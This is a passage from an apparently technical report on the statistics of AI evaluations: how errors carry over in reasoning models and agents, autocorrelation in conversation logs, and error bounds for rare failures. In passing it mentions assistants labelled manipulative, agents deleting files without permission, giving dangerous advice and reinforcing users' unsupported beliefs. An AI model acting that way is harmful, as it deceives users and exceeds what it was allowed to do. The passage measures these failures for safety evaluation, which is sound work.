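The models in that experiment date from 2025, and later tests have complicated the finding about thinking. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to check these drafts before writing their own. On 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics contest, one wrong draft reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 55% to 31% and that of GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 19%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94% to 90%. With so few problems, the drops for these two strongest models could easily be due to chance, and on some other contests their scores didn't fall.

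Correct drafts generally improved performance, so the harm came from the errors and not just from the extra text. Telling the models that a draft was wrong didn't solve the problem. In an arithmetic game where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, the new attempts still resembled the wrong draft.

The two studies may differ because of how the error relates to the next step. In the running-sum task, a thinking model could ignore its earlier answers when it looked up the next word. A draft solution may be harder to ignore because it concerns the same problem the model is trying to solve. An agent retrying a failed repair is closer to the draft-solution case, so evaluators shouldn't assume that thinking protects it from its earlier errors.

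In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, process a list of records and number each one. Around step 100, Serval changed the number in the model's previous answer to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

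The scoring rule determines whether this counts as carry-over of failures. If graders compare each number with the true count, the injected error caused every later failure. Sinha and colleagues instead scored a number as correct if it was one more than the number before it, and under that rule the injected error caused no failures. Evaluators who estimate γ should therefore state their scoring rule.

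Serval also found a cause of failure unrelated to earlier mistakes. Without added text, the count never went wrong in 8,000 steps. Inserting a block of irrelevant text before every message made it go wrong in all 20 runs. If some agent rollouts have cluttered tool outputs and others don't, this would produce lasting differences between them. The two sources can also combine, since the count rarely recovered once it had gone wrong. After a single correct reminder, four of 15 runs stayed correct to the end and five never recovered even briefly.

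Errors needn't spread to every later step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that corrupted one step in a correct chain of reasoning and made the model continue from there. According to a language-model judge, the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45% of cases, corrected it in 27% and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%. A simpler rule-based classifier gave 43% for the last figure, so the measured rate of carry-over depends heavily on the grader.

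Earlier mistakes also affect newer commercial models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' performance on spatial-reasoning problems with and without two mistakes in their own earlier turns. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rank correlation between its per-problem accuracy in the two conditions was only 0.52, which suggests that the mistakes could mislead it even on problems it usually solved. The correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These correlations reflect how much the mistakes changed which problems were difficult, but not how much overall accuracy fell.

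Injected errors may also differ from the errors agents make on their own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct artificial mistakes and found that the skill transferred poorly to the models' own mistakes. Models often repeated their own errors even when they detected them. An experiment that inserts obvious, random errors could therefore underestimate carry-over from an agent's more plausible ones.

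### Whether harmful behaviour persists

Most of these experiments concern wrong answers, but a safety evaluator may want to know whether an agent that has deleted one file without permission, or given one piece of dangerous advice, becomes more likely to do so again. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes a design that could be adapted to this question. The design places a "yes" or "no" in the model's previous turn and measures how this changes the log-odds of its answer to a different question. This is the kind of effect γ is supposed to measure, but here the experimenters choose the earlier answer.

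The best-known evidence that models fail to recover comes from ordinary tasks. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. Revealing the instructions for tasks such as coding a piece at a time, instead of all at once, lowered average performance from 90% to 65%. Models often guessed at missing details, proposed a solution too early and then relied on it even after new information contradicted it.

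Most of the decline came from greater variation between runs of the same task, and performance in the best runs dropped only slightly. This is consistent with an early wrong guess carrying over into the rest of the conversation. But the study compared two ways of giving instructions, not conversations with and without a wrong guess, so it doesn't measure how much damage the guess did. It also provides little evidence about harmful behaviour, because a model that sticks to a bad draft of code may still refuse a second dangerous request.

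In a smaller study, *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues measured an outcome closer to harm: whether a model would reinforce unsupported beliefs. They simulated 12-turn conversations with nine invented users. Each user had one conversation with no intervention, one with periodic reminders to stay grounded in evidence and one in which the model received a safety-minded persona at the start. Periodic reminders reduced the average score for endorsing the beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). The team detected no difference between periodic reminders and the one-time persona.

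Liu and colleagues scored whole conversations, so their results can't show whether endorsing a belief at turn 3 made the model more likely to endorse one at turn 4. The same user was pressing the same beliefs throughout, which could produce a run of bad replies even if none of them caused the next. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes more generally that requests can share a user or an incident, and that earlier responses affect later prompts. Both sources of dependence seem likely in conversations about harmful topics, where a user who gets one harmful answer may well ask for more.

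### An experiment that would decide the question

For a particular agent, the most convincing test would be to split rollouts at the moment of failure. Lee proposes something similar for Toolathlon, whose tasks run in containers that researchers can copy. At three-quarters of the way through a run, one copy would continue unchanged and another would return to the usual path or receive a prompt to do so. To measure carry-over from failures, evaluators could adapt this design:

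1. Save the agent's history and environment at many points in ordinary rollouts.
2. From each saved point, sample the next step repeatedly until there is at least one failure and one success.
3. Continue several copies from the failure and several from the success, for the same number of steps.
4. Compare how often the two groups fail 1, 5 and 20 steps later, clustering the error bars by task.

Both groups start with the same task, environment and history, and only random sampling determines which copies begin with a failure. Neither lasting differences nor drift before the split can therefore explain a gap between the groups. The agent also makes these failures itself, which avoids the problem with artificial errors.

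If the failure raised the chance of another failure from 1.6% to 61.6%, as it does in the running example's two-state chain, a dozen saved points would be enough to detect the effect. Distinguishing 15% from 5% would take about 140 independent continuations in each group. Step 2 requires many samples when failures are rare. At a rate of one in 1,000, evaluators would need about 1,000 samples to get one failure from a typical point, and might have to insert failures from earlier logs instead.

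Two further groups would show how one failure causes later ones. Evaluators would repair the environment in one group but leave the failure in the agent's history, and in the other they would remove the failure from the history but leave the environment damaged. If repairing the environment prevents most of the later failures, the developer should invest in backups and undo functions. If removing the failure from the history prevents most of them, the agent needs better context management.

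Evaluators can then compare the experiment's result with the raw log. In the software rollouts that Rahman and colleagues studied, the chance of an error was 37 percentage points higher after a wrong step than after a correct one. If the experiment showed a similar gap for such an agent, carry-over would account for nearly all of the dependence between neighbouring steps. If it showed no gap at any distance between steps, the agent's failures would cluster because of differences in the task, the environment or the earlier history. Evaluators could then use the correlations between distant steps to tell whether those differences last.

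For conversations, evaluators must also decide what the user does after the split. If both copies receive the same scripted messages, the experiment measures only the effect on the model. If a simulated user responds freely, the measured effect also includes any tendency of users to persist after a harmful answer. The scripted version is better for finding what to fix in the model, and the free version is better for predicting how often harm will recur in use.

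## How strong the dependence is in conversation logs

Splitting rollouts at the moment of failure would show why failures cluster, but an evaluator who only needs an error bar has to know how much they cluster, and can measure that from a large enough log without an experiment. Few people have published such measurements. The most detailed come from Schessl, who examined conversations between people and AI models to measure how often dependence between turns changes an analysis's conclusions.

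### Persistence in 202 conversations

Four German-speaking users held the 202 conversations with ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude. Schessl counts a user's message and the assistant's reply as one turn, which gives 11,639 turns. Conversations range from five to 507 turns, with a median of 35.

A language-model judge gave each turn three yes-or-no labels, for manipulative behaviour by the assistant, ideas that the user and assistant build up together, and new meanings for established terms. Schessl also calculated 66 numerical metrics, such as how far the meaning of one turn had moved from the last.

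The metrics' mean lag-1 autocorrelations ranged from −0.393 to 0.922, largely because of how the metrics were built. Running totals had autocorrelations of about 0.9 because each value includes all the earlier ones. Measures of movement from one turn to the next averaged about 0.17. An evaluator who scores each turn by whether the assistant has failed *so far* is also keeping a kind of running total, and can expect strong autocorrelation even if the failures themselves are independent.

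The manipulation label is the closest in the data to a pass-or-fail score. Its median autocorrelation within conversations was 0.35, compared with 0.31 and 0.16 for the other two labels. An autocorrelation of 0.35 gives a design effect of 2.1 under the formula for a long two-state chain.

That figure is probably far too low for the manipulation rate, because conversations also differed greatly in how much manipulation they contained. Schessl found that differences between conversation averages accounted for 40.3% of the label's total variation. With an autocorrelation of 0.35 and no lasting differences between conversations, the expected share would be about 3.5%.

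We can convert the 40.3% into a rough design effect. If all the conversations had the average length of 58 turns, the clustered variance would be 58 × 0.403, or about 23 times the textbook variance. The judge labelled about 24.4% of turns manipulative, so the half-width of a 95% interval would be:

- 0.8 percentage points if turns were independent
- 1.1 points after correcting for the lag-1 autocorrelation
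- 3.8 points after allowing for differences between conversations

Unequal conversation lengths would probably widen the last interval further. The lag-1 correction misses most of the uncertainty because Schessl measured autocorrelation around each conversation's own average, which removes any lasting difference between conversations. When the judge labels every turn of a conversation manipulative, that conversation's autocorrelation is undefined, but such conversations add a great deal to the uncertainty of the overall rate.

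### Correcting a correlation and correcting a rate

Schessl's main question was whether metrics and labels are correlated, which calls for a different correction from the one for a failure rate. An estimated correlation is essentially an average of products, where each product multiplies the metric's deviation from its mean by the label's deviation at the same turn. Suppose that the two series are unrelated and have lag-1 autocorrelations ρₓ and ρᵧ, both fading geometrically. Products k turns apart then have correlation (ρₓρᵧ)ᵏ, and summing over all distances gives

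effective sample size = n × (1 − ρₓρᵧ) / (1 + ρₓρᵧ)

If either series has no autocorrelation, the product ρₓρᵧ is zero and no correction is necessary.

In Schessl's worked example, a metric and a label have a correlation of 0.15 over 200 turns, with autocorrelations of 0.8 and 0.33 respectively. If the turns were independent, the p-value, the chance of a correlation at least this strong when no real association exists, would be 0.034, below the usual 0.05 threshold. Accounting for the product of the autocorrelations, 0.264, reduces the effective sample size to 116.5 and raises the p-value to 0.11.

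A failure rate involves only one series, with lag-1 autocorrelation r, and the formula for a long two-state chain gives it an effective sample size of

n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

Schessl uses this one-series form as a cautious bound for correlations. In the worked example, it would leave only 22 effective turns and a p-value of about 0.50. The form adds no extra caution when applied to a failure rate.

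Using the two-series formula for a failure rate could therefore miss most of the variance that dependence adds. If a label has autocorrelation 0.35 and a metric has 0.17, their product is only 0.06, so dependence adds about 13% to the variance of their correlation. But the label's autocorrelation more than doubles the variance of the label's rate.

### Thirty associations that lost significance

Schessl ran 113 tests, each for an association between a metric and a label. With turns treated as independent, 65 associations were significant after a standard adjustment for multiple testing. Schessl then required each of these to pass both the two-series correction and a bootstrap that resampled whole conversations. Thirty of the 65 (46.2%) lost significance.

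The bootstrap decided every case. All 65 associations would have passed the two-series correction alone.

The two methods gave very different results for one of the lost associations, a correlation of 0.186 between the manipulation label and a cumulative metric with autocorrelation 0.922, measured over 11,395 turns. With the two-series correction, the effective sample was still 6,260 turns, which made the association overwhelmingly significant. Resampling conversations gave a p-value of 0.059, about what 100 independent turns would give. When Schessl measured both series relative to their averages in each conversation, the correlation fell to 0.024, so the association came almost entirely from some conversations having high values of both.

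Correcting only for lag-1 autocorrelation can therefore leave an error bar much too narrow. A metric's lag-1 autocorrelation also doesn't reliably show which results are doubtful. For the manipulation label, half of the associations survived both among metrics with autocorrelations up to 0.25 and among those with higher autocorrelations.

Lasting differences between conversations are a likely reason, but Schessl's comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The autocorrelation of a cumulative metric can also decay more slowly than the formula assumes, and the bootstrap allows for this too.

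Some real associations may have lost significance because the stricter test has less power to detect them, so the 46.2% is also not the share of associations that are false. A separate analysis, which left out 36 conversations that Schessl had set aside, found 35 associations that passed the stricter test and 21 that passed only the simple test. In the 36 conversations, 10 of the 35 replicated, compared with 2 of the 21. Associations that passed the stricter test therefore replicated more often, but most of them still failed to replicate in this small sample.

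### Conversations between people

Schessl repeated the analysis on three public collections of conversations between people, using simpler metrics and human-assigned labels. DailyDialog contains everyday dialogues, MELD contains dialogues with sentiment labels, and Switchboard contains telephone calls. A fourth collection, AnnoMI, contains counselling demonstrations. The table gives median label autocorrelations for the AI conversations and means for the rest.

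| Collection | Conversations or recordings | Label autocorrelations | Associations that lost significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with AI | 202 | 0.16 to 0.35 | 30 of 65 (46.2%) |
| DailyDialog | 2,000 | −0.35 and 0.03 | 0 of 23 (0%) |
| MELD | 1,015 | 0.00 | 0 of 11 (0%) |
| Switchboard | 1,150 | −0.31 and −0.04 | 1 of 19 (5.3%) |
| AnnoMI | 119 | 0.03 to 0.21 | 4 of 21 (19.0%) |

The first three public collections show that ignoring dependence doesn't always change the conclusions. Their labels had little or no positive autocorrelation, and with a thousand or more conversations, a correlation can stay significant even if its error bar widens. But failure rates are usually published with intervals, and ignoring dependence can make an interval too narrow even when it doesn't change any test result.

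Schessl calculated 24 correlations from the counselling dialogues, then estimated their confidence intervals by resampling either single utterances or whole recordings. The intervals were wider with whole recordings, by a median factor of 1.725, which is equivalent to a design effect of about 3. The factors ranged from 0.989 to 4.005, with the largest for running totals.

In AnnoMI, the label for whether a therapist reflected back what the client said had a lag-1 autocorrelation of only 0.034. The two-series formula would therefore have made almost no correction to the interval for the label's correlation with utterance length, but resampling recordings widened that interval by a factor of 1.83. A low lag-1 autocorrelation is thus weak evidence that an evaluator can safely pool turns.

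### Simulations with no real association

In real data, nobody knows which associations are false, so Schessl simulated thousands of datasets with the same number and lengths of conversations but no association between metric and label. A test at the 5% level should find an association in about 5% of these datasets.

When at least one series had no autocorrelation, the test that assumed independent turns was accurate, with error rates between 4.7% and 5.7%. When both series were autocorrelated, its error rate rose as high as 70.6%. Even with a label autocorrelation of 0.35, it reached 20.1%. With the two-series correction, error rates still reached 52.0%, while resampling conversations kept them between 4.7% and 6.3%.

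The simulated conversations had no lasting differences, so the two-series correction must have failed for other reasons. Estimates of autocorrelation come out too low in short series, for reasons covered in a later section. For some simulated labels, the correlation between turns also fell more slowly with distance than the formula assumes. With a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9, their outcomes ten turns apart had a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.35 in a two-state chain. Adding lasting differences would probably have made the correction perform even worse.

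Schessl's combined test counts an association only if it passes both the two-series correction and the bootstrap. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 6.2%, but it can miss weak associations. When the true correlation was 0.05 and the series were very persistent, it detected the association in 28% of datasets. The simple test detected it in 83%, but under similar dependence it also reported an association 61% of the time when none existed.

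### How often researchers ignore the problem

Schessl also searched for papers that evaluate conversations turn by turn. The search covered two other sources and 69,717 entries in the ACL Anthology, a library of language-technology papers. It found 443 records, and Schessl could screen 256 of them in full text. A program flagged 208 of those as possibly testing pooled turns. Ten of the flagged records contained vocabulary about dependence. Schessl read those ten and found only two outside studies that handled dependence statistically, one of which was Li and colleagues' survival analysis of inconsistent answers.

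The other 206 papers may not have made a mistake. The program searched for statistical terms near words such as "turn" or "utterance", and Schessl didn't check most of its flags by hand. A paper could also have handled dependence without using the expected vocabulary. The 443 records also include duplicates, with only 302 distinct titles.

A separate audit read papers more closely but covered a convenience sample of 30. Twenty had no relevant tests. Of the remaining ten, five ignored dependence, four dealt with it partly, and one avoided it by averaging over each person before testing. The largest test among the five that ignored dependence pooled 15,345 responses. The audit shows that the problem occurs in published work, but not how common it is.

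In the first version of the paper, Schessl claimed in the title that 42% of turn-level findings "may be spurious", and in the abstract that virtually all current evaluation pipelines fail to correct for dependence. The current version is more careful and omits both claims.

### Four users and choices made afterwards

One user accounts for 79.1% of the turns, so the 202 conversations may contain much less information about people in general than 202 conversations with different users would. Schessl repeated the analysis leaving out one user at a time, using the cautious one-series bound. The share of associations that lost significance ranged from 43.3% to 67.5% and was highest without the dominant user. With all four users, the same method gave 47.8%. The broad finding therefore doesn't depend on that one person, but four users are too few to estimate how much users vary.

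Schessl also chose how to prepare the data after seeing initial results. Some metrics have no meaningful value at the start of a conversation, because they compare a turn with earlier ones. The main analysis treats those starting values as missing, and the share of lost associations is 46.2%. Keeping the values as originally computed reduces it to 36.1%. Treating them as missing seems more sensible, but that choice adds about ten points to the headline figure.

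### Dependence created by the grader

The judge may have caused some of the persistence in the labels. It summarised the whole conversation, then labelled turns in batches of 30. With each batch after the first, it received the summary and its own annotations for the five preceding turns. A computational linguist reviewed a sample and found no systematic problems, but nobody measured how closely independent graders would agree.

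Such a judge could create dependence between labels even when the failures themselves are independent. Suppose it copies its previous label with probability c and otherwise grades the turn correctly. The labels then form a two-state Markov chain with a lag-1 autocorrelation of c, so a judge that copied 35% of the time would produce an autocorrelation of 0.35. The expected value of the estimated failure rate would stay the same, but its variance would roughly double.

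The summary could distort the labels more. If it describes a conversation as manipulative, the judge may be more likely to label every turn manipulative, which would increase the differences between conversations. Some of the 40.3% could therefore come from the judge. Schessl looked for unusual numbers of label changes at the boundaries between batches, but the recorded boundaries may not match the batches the judge received, so this check is weak evidence.

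*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested a similar effect experimentally. Judges scored fixed answers from 0 to 5, sometimes with a random score below 4 presented as an earlier evaluation. An independent judge would give the same average score either way, but the paper concludes that prior scores compromise independence. However, its judges saw an earlier score for the same answer, which may influence them more than labels for previous turns would.

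Regrading everything with the same judge is unlikely to help, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. A larger judge may not help either, since *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found no apparent relation between a model's size and the correlation among its repeated ratings.

Evaluators can measure how much dependence the grading procedure adds by grading a sample of conversations twice. In the first pass, the judge sees its earlier labels. In the second, it grades turns in random order and sees the preceding conversation but no labels or summary. If the autocorrelation or the differences between conversations shrink in the second pass, the first procedure created some of the dependence. The error bar should account for all the dependence in the final labels, but evaluators shouldn't attribute all of it to the model.

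### Failures in agent logs

There is very little direct evidence of how strong the dependence is for AI agents. No published study seems to report both the autocorrelation of failures at several lags and the intraclass correlation for whole rollouts. The closest substitute may be the lag-1 autocorrelations of about 0.37 and 0.53 implied by Rahman and colleagues' error rates, which pool good and bad rollouts.

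Lee's estimate for off-path tool calls, which aren't necessarily failures, was higher in runs that eventually failed (24.7 percentage points) than in runs that succeeded (20.7). In a long two-state chain, the overall figure of 22.7 points would give a design effect of about 1.6, but an error bar would also have to account for the between-run differences that Lee removed.

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, measured how much of an agent's history consists of failed actions and the resulting error messages. For Qwen3-8B on simulated household tasks, the average was 6.7% over all runs, but only 27% of runs contained any errors. If failed steps take up about as much text as other steps, then about 6.7% of steps failed. If those failures were independent, 27% of runs would contain an error within five steps. Household tasks usually take longer than that, so the errors were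 probably concentrated in certain runs.

Wang and colleagues also inserted failed actions into unfinished runs without changing the environment or the number of actions left. This reduced the eventual success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral text of the same length. A record of past failures can therefore harm an agent's performance, but the experiment measured success on the whole task, not the autocorrelation of failed steps.

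Coding agents provide some extreme cases. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes a run in which the agent failed 183 times to edit the same file before reaching its cost limit. One such rollout would contain nearly as many failures as all 100 rollouts in the running example. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an agent that had just made a failed edit had a 57.2% chance of eventually getting it right, and that chance fell as failures accumulated. Either carry-over or a few very difficult edits could explain this decline.

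Autocorrelation estimates from existing logs can be misleading if success ends the record. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), agents made another tool call in the next turn after 89.4% of failed first calls, but after only 11.9% of successful ones. This left 2,200 second calls after a failure and 281 after a success. Any estimate of the failure rate after a success would use only those 281 calls, which may come from unusually difficult tasks. A pooled failure rate would also give extra weight to runs whose first call failed.

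*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that most of the published evidence on how errors affect later steps is observational, and that task difficulty may partly explain the apparent effect. In the 95 failed runs it examined, the median distance from the original fault to the visible failure was 67% of the run. A study that compares only neighbouring steps could miss connections that span this much of a run.

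### A dataset that would fill the gap

Researchers could start with existing records. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which introduced the Toolathlon benchmark, found that tool-call errors were associated with lower success for most models. Lee analysed 7,003 Toolathlon runs, and the tasks take about 20 tool-calling turns on average, so the logs should contain around 140,000 turns. An analyst could mark each call that returned an error and calculate the correlations between errors at different distances between calls. With up to three runs per model and task, the analyst could also separate differences between tasks from differences between runs. However, this would measure failed tool calls, and harmful actions often produce no error message.

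A better dataset would record pass-or-fail scores for actions that matter. A reasonable design would use 100 tasks, run each one five times from a fresh environment, and score 50 steps per rollout. The researchers would need to:

- state what counts as a new failure and what merely continues an earlier one
- let rollouts continue after a failure where that is safe
- hide earlier scores from the grader, and have people check a random sample
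- publish every score with its task, rollout and step number, including rollouts with no failures

The resulting 25,000 scores would include 15,000 pairs of steps 20 apart, so even a correlation of 0.05 at that distance should be detectable if the failure rate is around 4%. The researchers could also compare the clustered error bar with the textbook one. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, the same dataset would contain only about 25 failures, so its estimates of dependence would be very uncertain.

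## What a short record with few or no failures can show

Developers most need a reliable bound on the rate of failures that almost never happen, such as an agent deleting a customer's data. Dependence between these failures is also the hardest to measure, because a log must contain several of them to show whether they cluster. A safety evaluation may well end with 60 rollouts of 50 steps and no failures. The upper bound on the per-step failure rate could then be 0.1% or 4.9%, depending on an assumption about dependence that we can't test from the log.

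### Why short rollouts understate dependence

Even when failures are common, estimates of autocorrelation from short sequences come out too low on average. If the true lag-1 autocorrelation is r and the sequence has n values, the bias is roughly

bias ≈ −(1 + 3r)/n

Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, give this formula for the maximum-likelihood estimate and credit it to Tanaka (1984) and to Cordeiro and Klein (1994). Work on the problem dates back at least to 1954, when Kendall and Marriott and Pope published papers on it. The formula applies to normally distributed measurements, so it is only a rough guide for pass-or-fail outcomes.

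If r is 0.6, the average estimate would be about 0.54 from rollouts of 50 steps and 0.32 from rollouts of 10 steps. For a two-state chain, these low estimates would reduce the apparent design effect from 3.85 to 3.3 at 50 steps and from 3.25 to 1.8 at 10 steps.

Much of the bias arises because the analyst has to estimate the average from the same short sequence. A run of failures raises the rollout's average, which makes the failures look less unusual than they are. *Bias Correction of Persistence Measures in Fractionally Integrated Models* (2013) cites evidence that, for series with long memory, the bias is worse when analysts subtract the sample average than when they know the true average.

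Correcting the bias makes each estimate noisier. In simulations of 15-value sequences, Sørbye and colleagues cut the average bias from −0.080 to −0.0015, but the variance rose by half and the typical total error grew from 0.263 to 0.286. With 30 values, the total error hardly changed. Evaluators with many rollouts have more reason to correct the bias than these single-sequence errors imply, because averaging over rollouts reduces the noise but not the bias.

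Research on streaks in basketball had a closely related problem. A 1985 study by Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky concluded that players have no "hot hand", meaning they are no more likely to score after a run of successful shots. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved that the study's measure was biased against finding a hot hand. (This is Joshua Miller, not the Miller who recommends clustered standard errors.) When they corrected the bias, they found significant streaks in the same data.

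Their simplest example is a fair coin tossed three times. Six of the eight possible sequences contain a toss that follows a head. The share of heads among those tosses, calculated for each sequence and then averaged over the six, is 5/12, not 1/2. In 50-step rollouts where each step fails independently with probability 4%, the average share of failures among steps that follow a failure, calculated the same way, is only 2.7%.

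Adding up the counts before dividing largely solves this problem. Across the eight coin sequences, eight tosses follow a head and four of them are heads, which gives exactly one half. Miller and Sanjurjo note that weighting sequences by their number of such tosses makes the bias smaller, and that the bias then vanishes as the number of sequences grows. But their sequences all come from the same coin, and pooling rollouts of different quality would instead make carry-over look stronger than it is.

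### Which average to subtract

The estimated autocorrelation can change greatly depending on which average is subtracted. If a rollout's n steps fail independently at a constant rate, every order of its failures is equally likely. An estimator like Schessl's, which subtracts each sequence's own average, then gives −1/(n − 1) on average, or −0.02 for 50 steps, however much the rollouts differ from each other. Subtracting the average across all rollouts instead would give about 0.2 if the ICC was 0.2.

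For an error bar, evaluators should subtract the overall average, as the clustered standard error does. This captures heterogeneity and carry-over together but can't separate them. To look for carry-over, evaluators should subtract each rollout's own average, which removes heterogeneity, and allow for the bias this introduces.

Autocorrelation is undefined for a rollout without failures, because every outcome equals the average and the formula divides zero by zero. In the running example with a shared failure rate, 64 of the 100 rollouts would drop out for this reason. Schessl counts the autocorrelation of a constant metric sequence as zero, which pulls the average autocorrelation towards no dependence.

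A rollout with a single failure is hardly more informative. Whatever caused the failure, its estimate is about −0.02 for 50 steps, or roughly zero if the failure comes first or last. If steps are independent and the failure rate is one in 1,000, about 95% of 50-step rollouts will have no failures, and nearly all the rest will have exactly one.

Otero (2026), in *Trend-concordance grey incidence with likelinesses*, tested how many yes-or-no outcomes are needed to correct an interval for dependence. The simulations used two-state chains with autocorrelations up to 0.6 and intervals meant to contain the true rate 90% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it 91% to 96% of the time when the autocorrelation was known. When Otero estimated the autocorrelation from the same data, the correction recovered most of the coverage lost to dependence with 20 or more outcomes, but not with ten.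 Rare failures would require much longer sequences, because clustering can't be estimated from 20 steps with no failures.

### Intervals that shrink to nothing

The textbook error bar is most clearly wrong when there are no failures. With s = 0, the standard error √(s(1 − s)/n) is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this wrongly suggests certainty. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell-curve approximation for large samples.) The clustered standard error and the cluster bootstrap have the same defect. The bootstrap has it because resampling a record without failures can never produce one.

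The problem remains with a few failures. When one to three rollouts out of 60 fail, the textbook interval for the per-rollout failure rate extends below zero. The clustered interval for the per-step rate can also extend below zero, and would run from −0.06% to 0.20% if one rollout had two failed steps and the other 59 had none.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated evaluations in which the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 1. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the bell curve contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse in smaller samples. When questions came in related groups, neither the simple intervals nor the version adjusted for clustering was accurate in small samples. Safety evaluations are probably harder than these simulations because their failure rates are close to zero.

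For independent outcomes, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, in which every failure rate is equally likely. With no failures in 3,000 independent steps, the upper limits of these intervals are 0.13% and 0.12%, respectively. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval also works, but it tends to be wider than necessary.

### The rule of three

When there are no failures, evaluators can calculate an upper bound directly. If n independent steps each fail with probability x, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − x)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of x at which this chance falls to 5%:

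(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − x) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

For small x, ln(1 − x) is almost exactly −x, so

x ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For 3,000 steps it gives 0.1%.

The bound means that if the failure rate were above 0.1%, the chance of observing no failures would be at most 5%, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%, because a statement about the probability of the rate itself requires a prior.

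A clean record also predicts less about future rollouts than it may seem to. Starting from a uniform prior on the per-rollout failure rate, an evaluator who has seen 60 clean rollouts should put the probability of at least one failure in the next 60 at about 50%. With another common prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, the probability is 29%. Zhao and colleagues warn that when there are few or no failures, assumptions made only to complete the prior can determine the conclusion.

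### Sixty rollouts without a failure

If steps within a rollout depend on each other, evaluators can count rollouts instead of steps. With 60 independent rollouts, the chance that none fails is (1 − P)⁶⁰, where P is the per-rollout failure rate. This chance is 5% when P is 4.9%, so if none of the 60 fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on P is 4.9%. The bound holds for any pattern of dependence within a rollout.

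The per-step rate also depends on how many steps fail in a rollout that fails at all. For rollouts of m steps,

per-step rate = per-rollout rate × (average number of failures in a failing rollout) / m

If steps are independent and failures are rare, a failing rollout nearly always has just one failed step. The bound on the per-step failure rate is then 4.9%/50, or about 0.1%, the same as before.

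In a two-state chain where half of all failures are followed by another, the chance of a failure after a success is 0.5x/(1 − x). The whole log is free of failures with probability

[ (1 − x) × (1 − 0.5x/(1 − x))⁴⁹ ]⁶⁰

which equals 5% when x is about 0.2%. The average burst contains two failures, so the same clean record is compatible with twice the failure rate. If each rollout fails either at every step or at none, the bound is 4.9%.

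The table also includes a case in which each rollout has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The last column shows what happens if evaluators divide 3 by the effective sample size.

| Pattern within a rollout | Failures per failing rollout | 95% upper bound per step | 3 / effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 1.0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Two-state chain, half of failures followed by another | 2.0 | 0.20% | 0.29% |
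| Shared rate, ICC = 0.2 | 4.7 | 0.46% | 1.1% |
| Every step fails or none does | 50 | 4.9% | 5.0% |

Evaluators can't tell from a log without failures which row applies, because it contains no failing rollout in which to count failures. Without other evidence, the only per-step bound they can defend is 4.9%.

Even that holds only if the 60 rollouts are independent. If they are six runs of each of ten tasks, and all runs of a task succeed or fail together, the evaluation has only ten independent observations, and the bound for new tasks is 26%.

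### Why the effective sample size gives the wrong bound

For the chain, the design effect is 2.92, so 3,000 steps have an effective sample size of 1,027. The rule of three then gives a bound of 0.29%, but the correct bound is 0.20%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) attributes the error to the formula for effective sample size, which is based on the variance of an average and so uses only the correlations between pairs of outcomes. The chance of seeing no failures depends on the joint distribution of all the outcomes, which pairwise correlations don't determine.

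When failures are rare, the chance of a clean record in the chain depends on how many bursts begin, and therefore on the average burst length, which is 2. The variance depends on the average squared length, which is 6, because one burst of six failures adds much more variance than three bursts of two. Dividing the average squared length by the average length gives a design effect of about 3. The two calculations agree only if all bursts are equally long, which is why the effective sample size works in the last row of the table.

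*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* uses two models of repeated attempts at security tasks to prove that the average success rate and the correlation between any two attempts don't determine the chance of at least one success. The same mathematics applies to failures. Suppose that 10% of steps fail and any two steps of a rollout have a correlation of 0.1. In the first model, rollouts' failure rates follow a beta distribution, and every rollout fails if it runs long enough. In the second, about 53% of rollouts have a failure rate of 19% and the rest never fail, so the chance of at least one failure can't exceed about 53%. Using the effective sample size gives a limit of 65%, which is wrong for both models.

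The error can therefore go in either direction, but for rare failures it is on the cautious side. The same paper derives a lower limit on the chance of at least one failure from the average rate and the correlations:

chance of at least one failure ≥ (expected number of failures)² / (expected squared number of failures)

When failures are rare, this lower limit is almost the same as the chance implied by the effective sample size. So for the chain, 0.29% is close to the highest bound that any process with the same pairwise correlations could have. This helps evaluators who know the correlations from other logs, but they can't estimate the correlations from a log with no failures.

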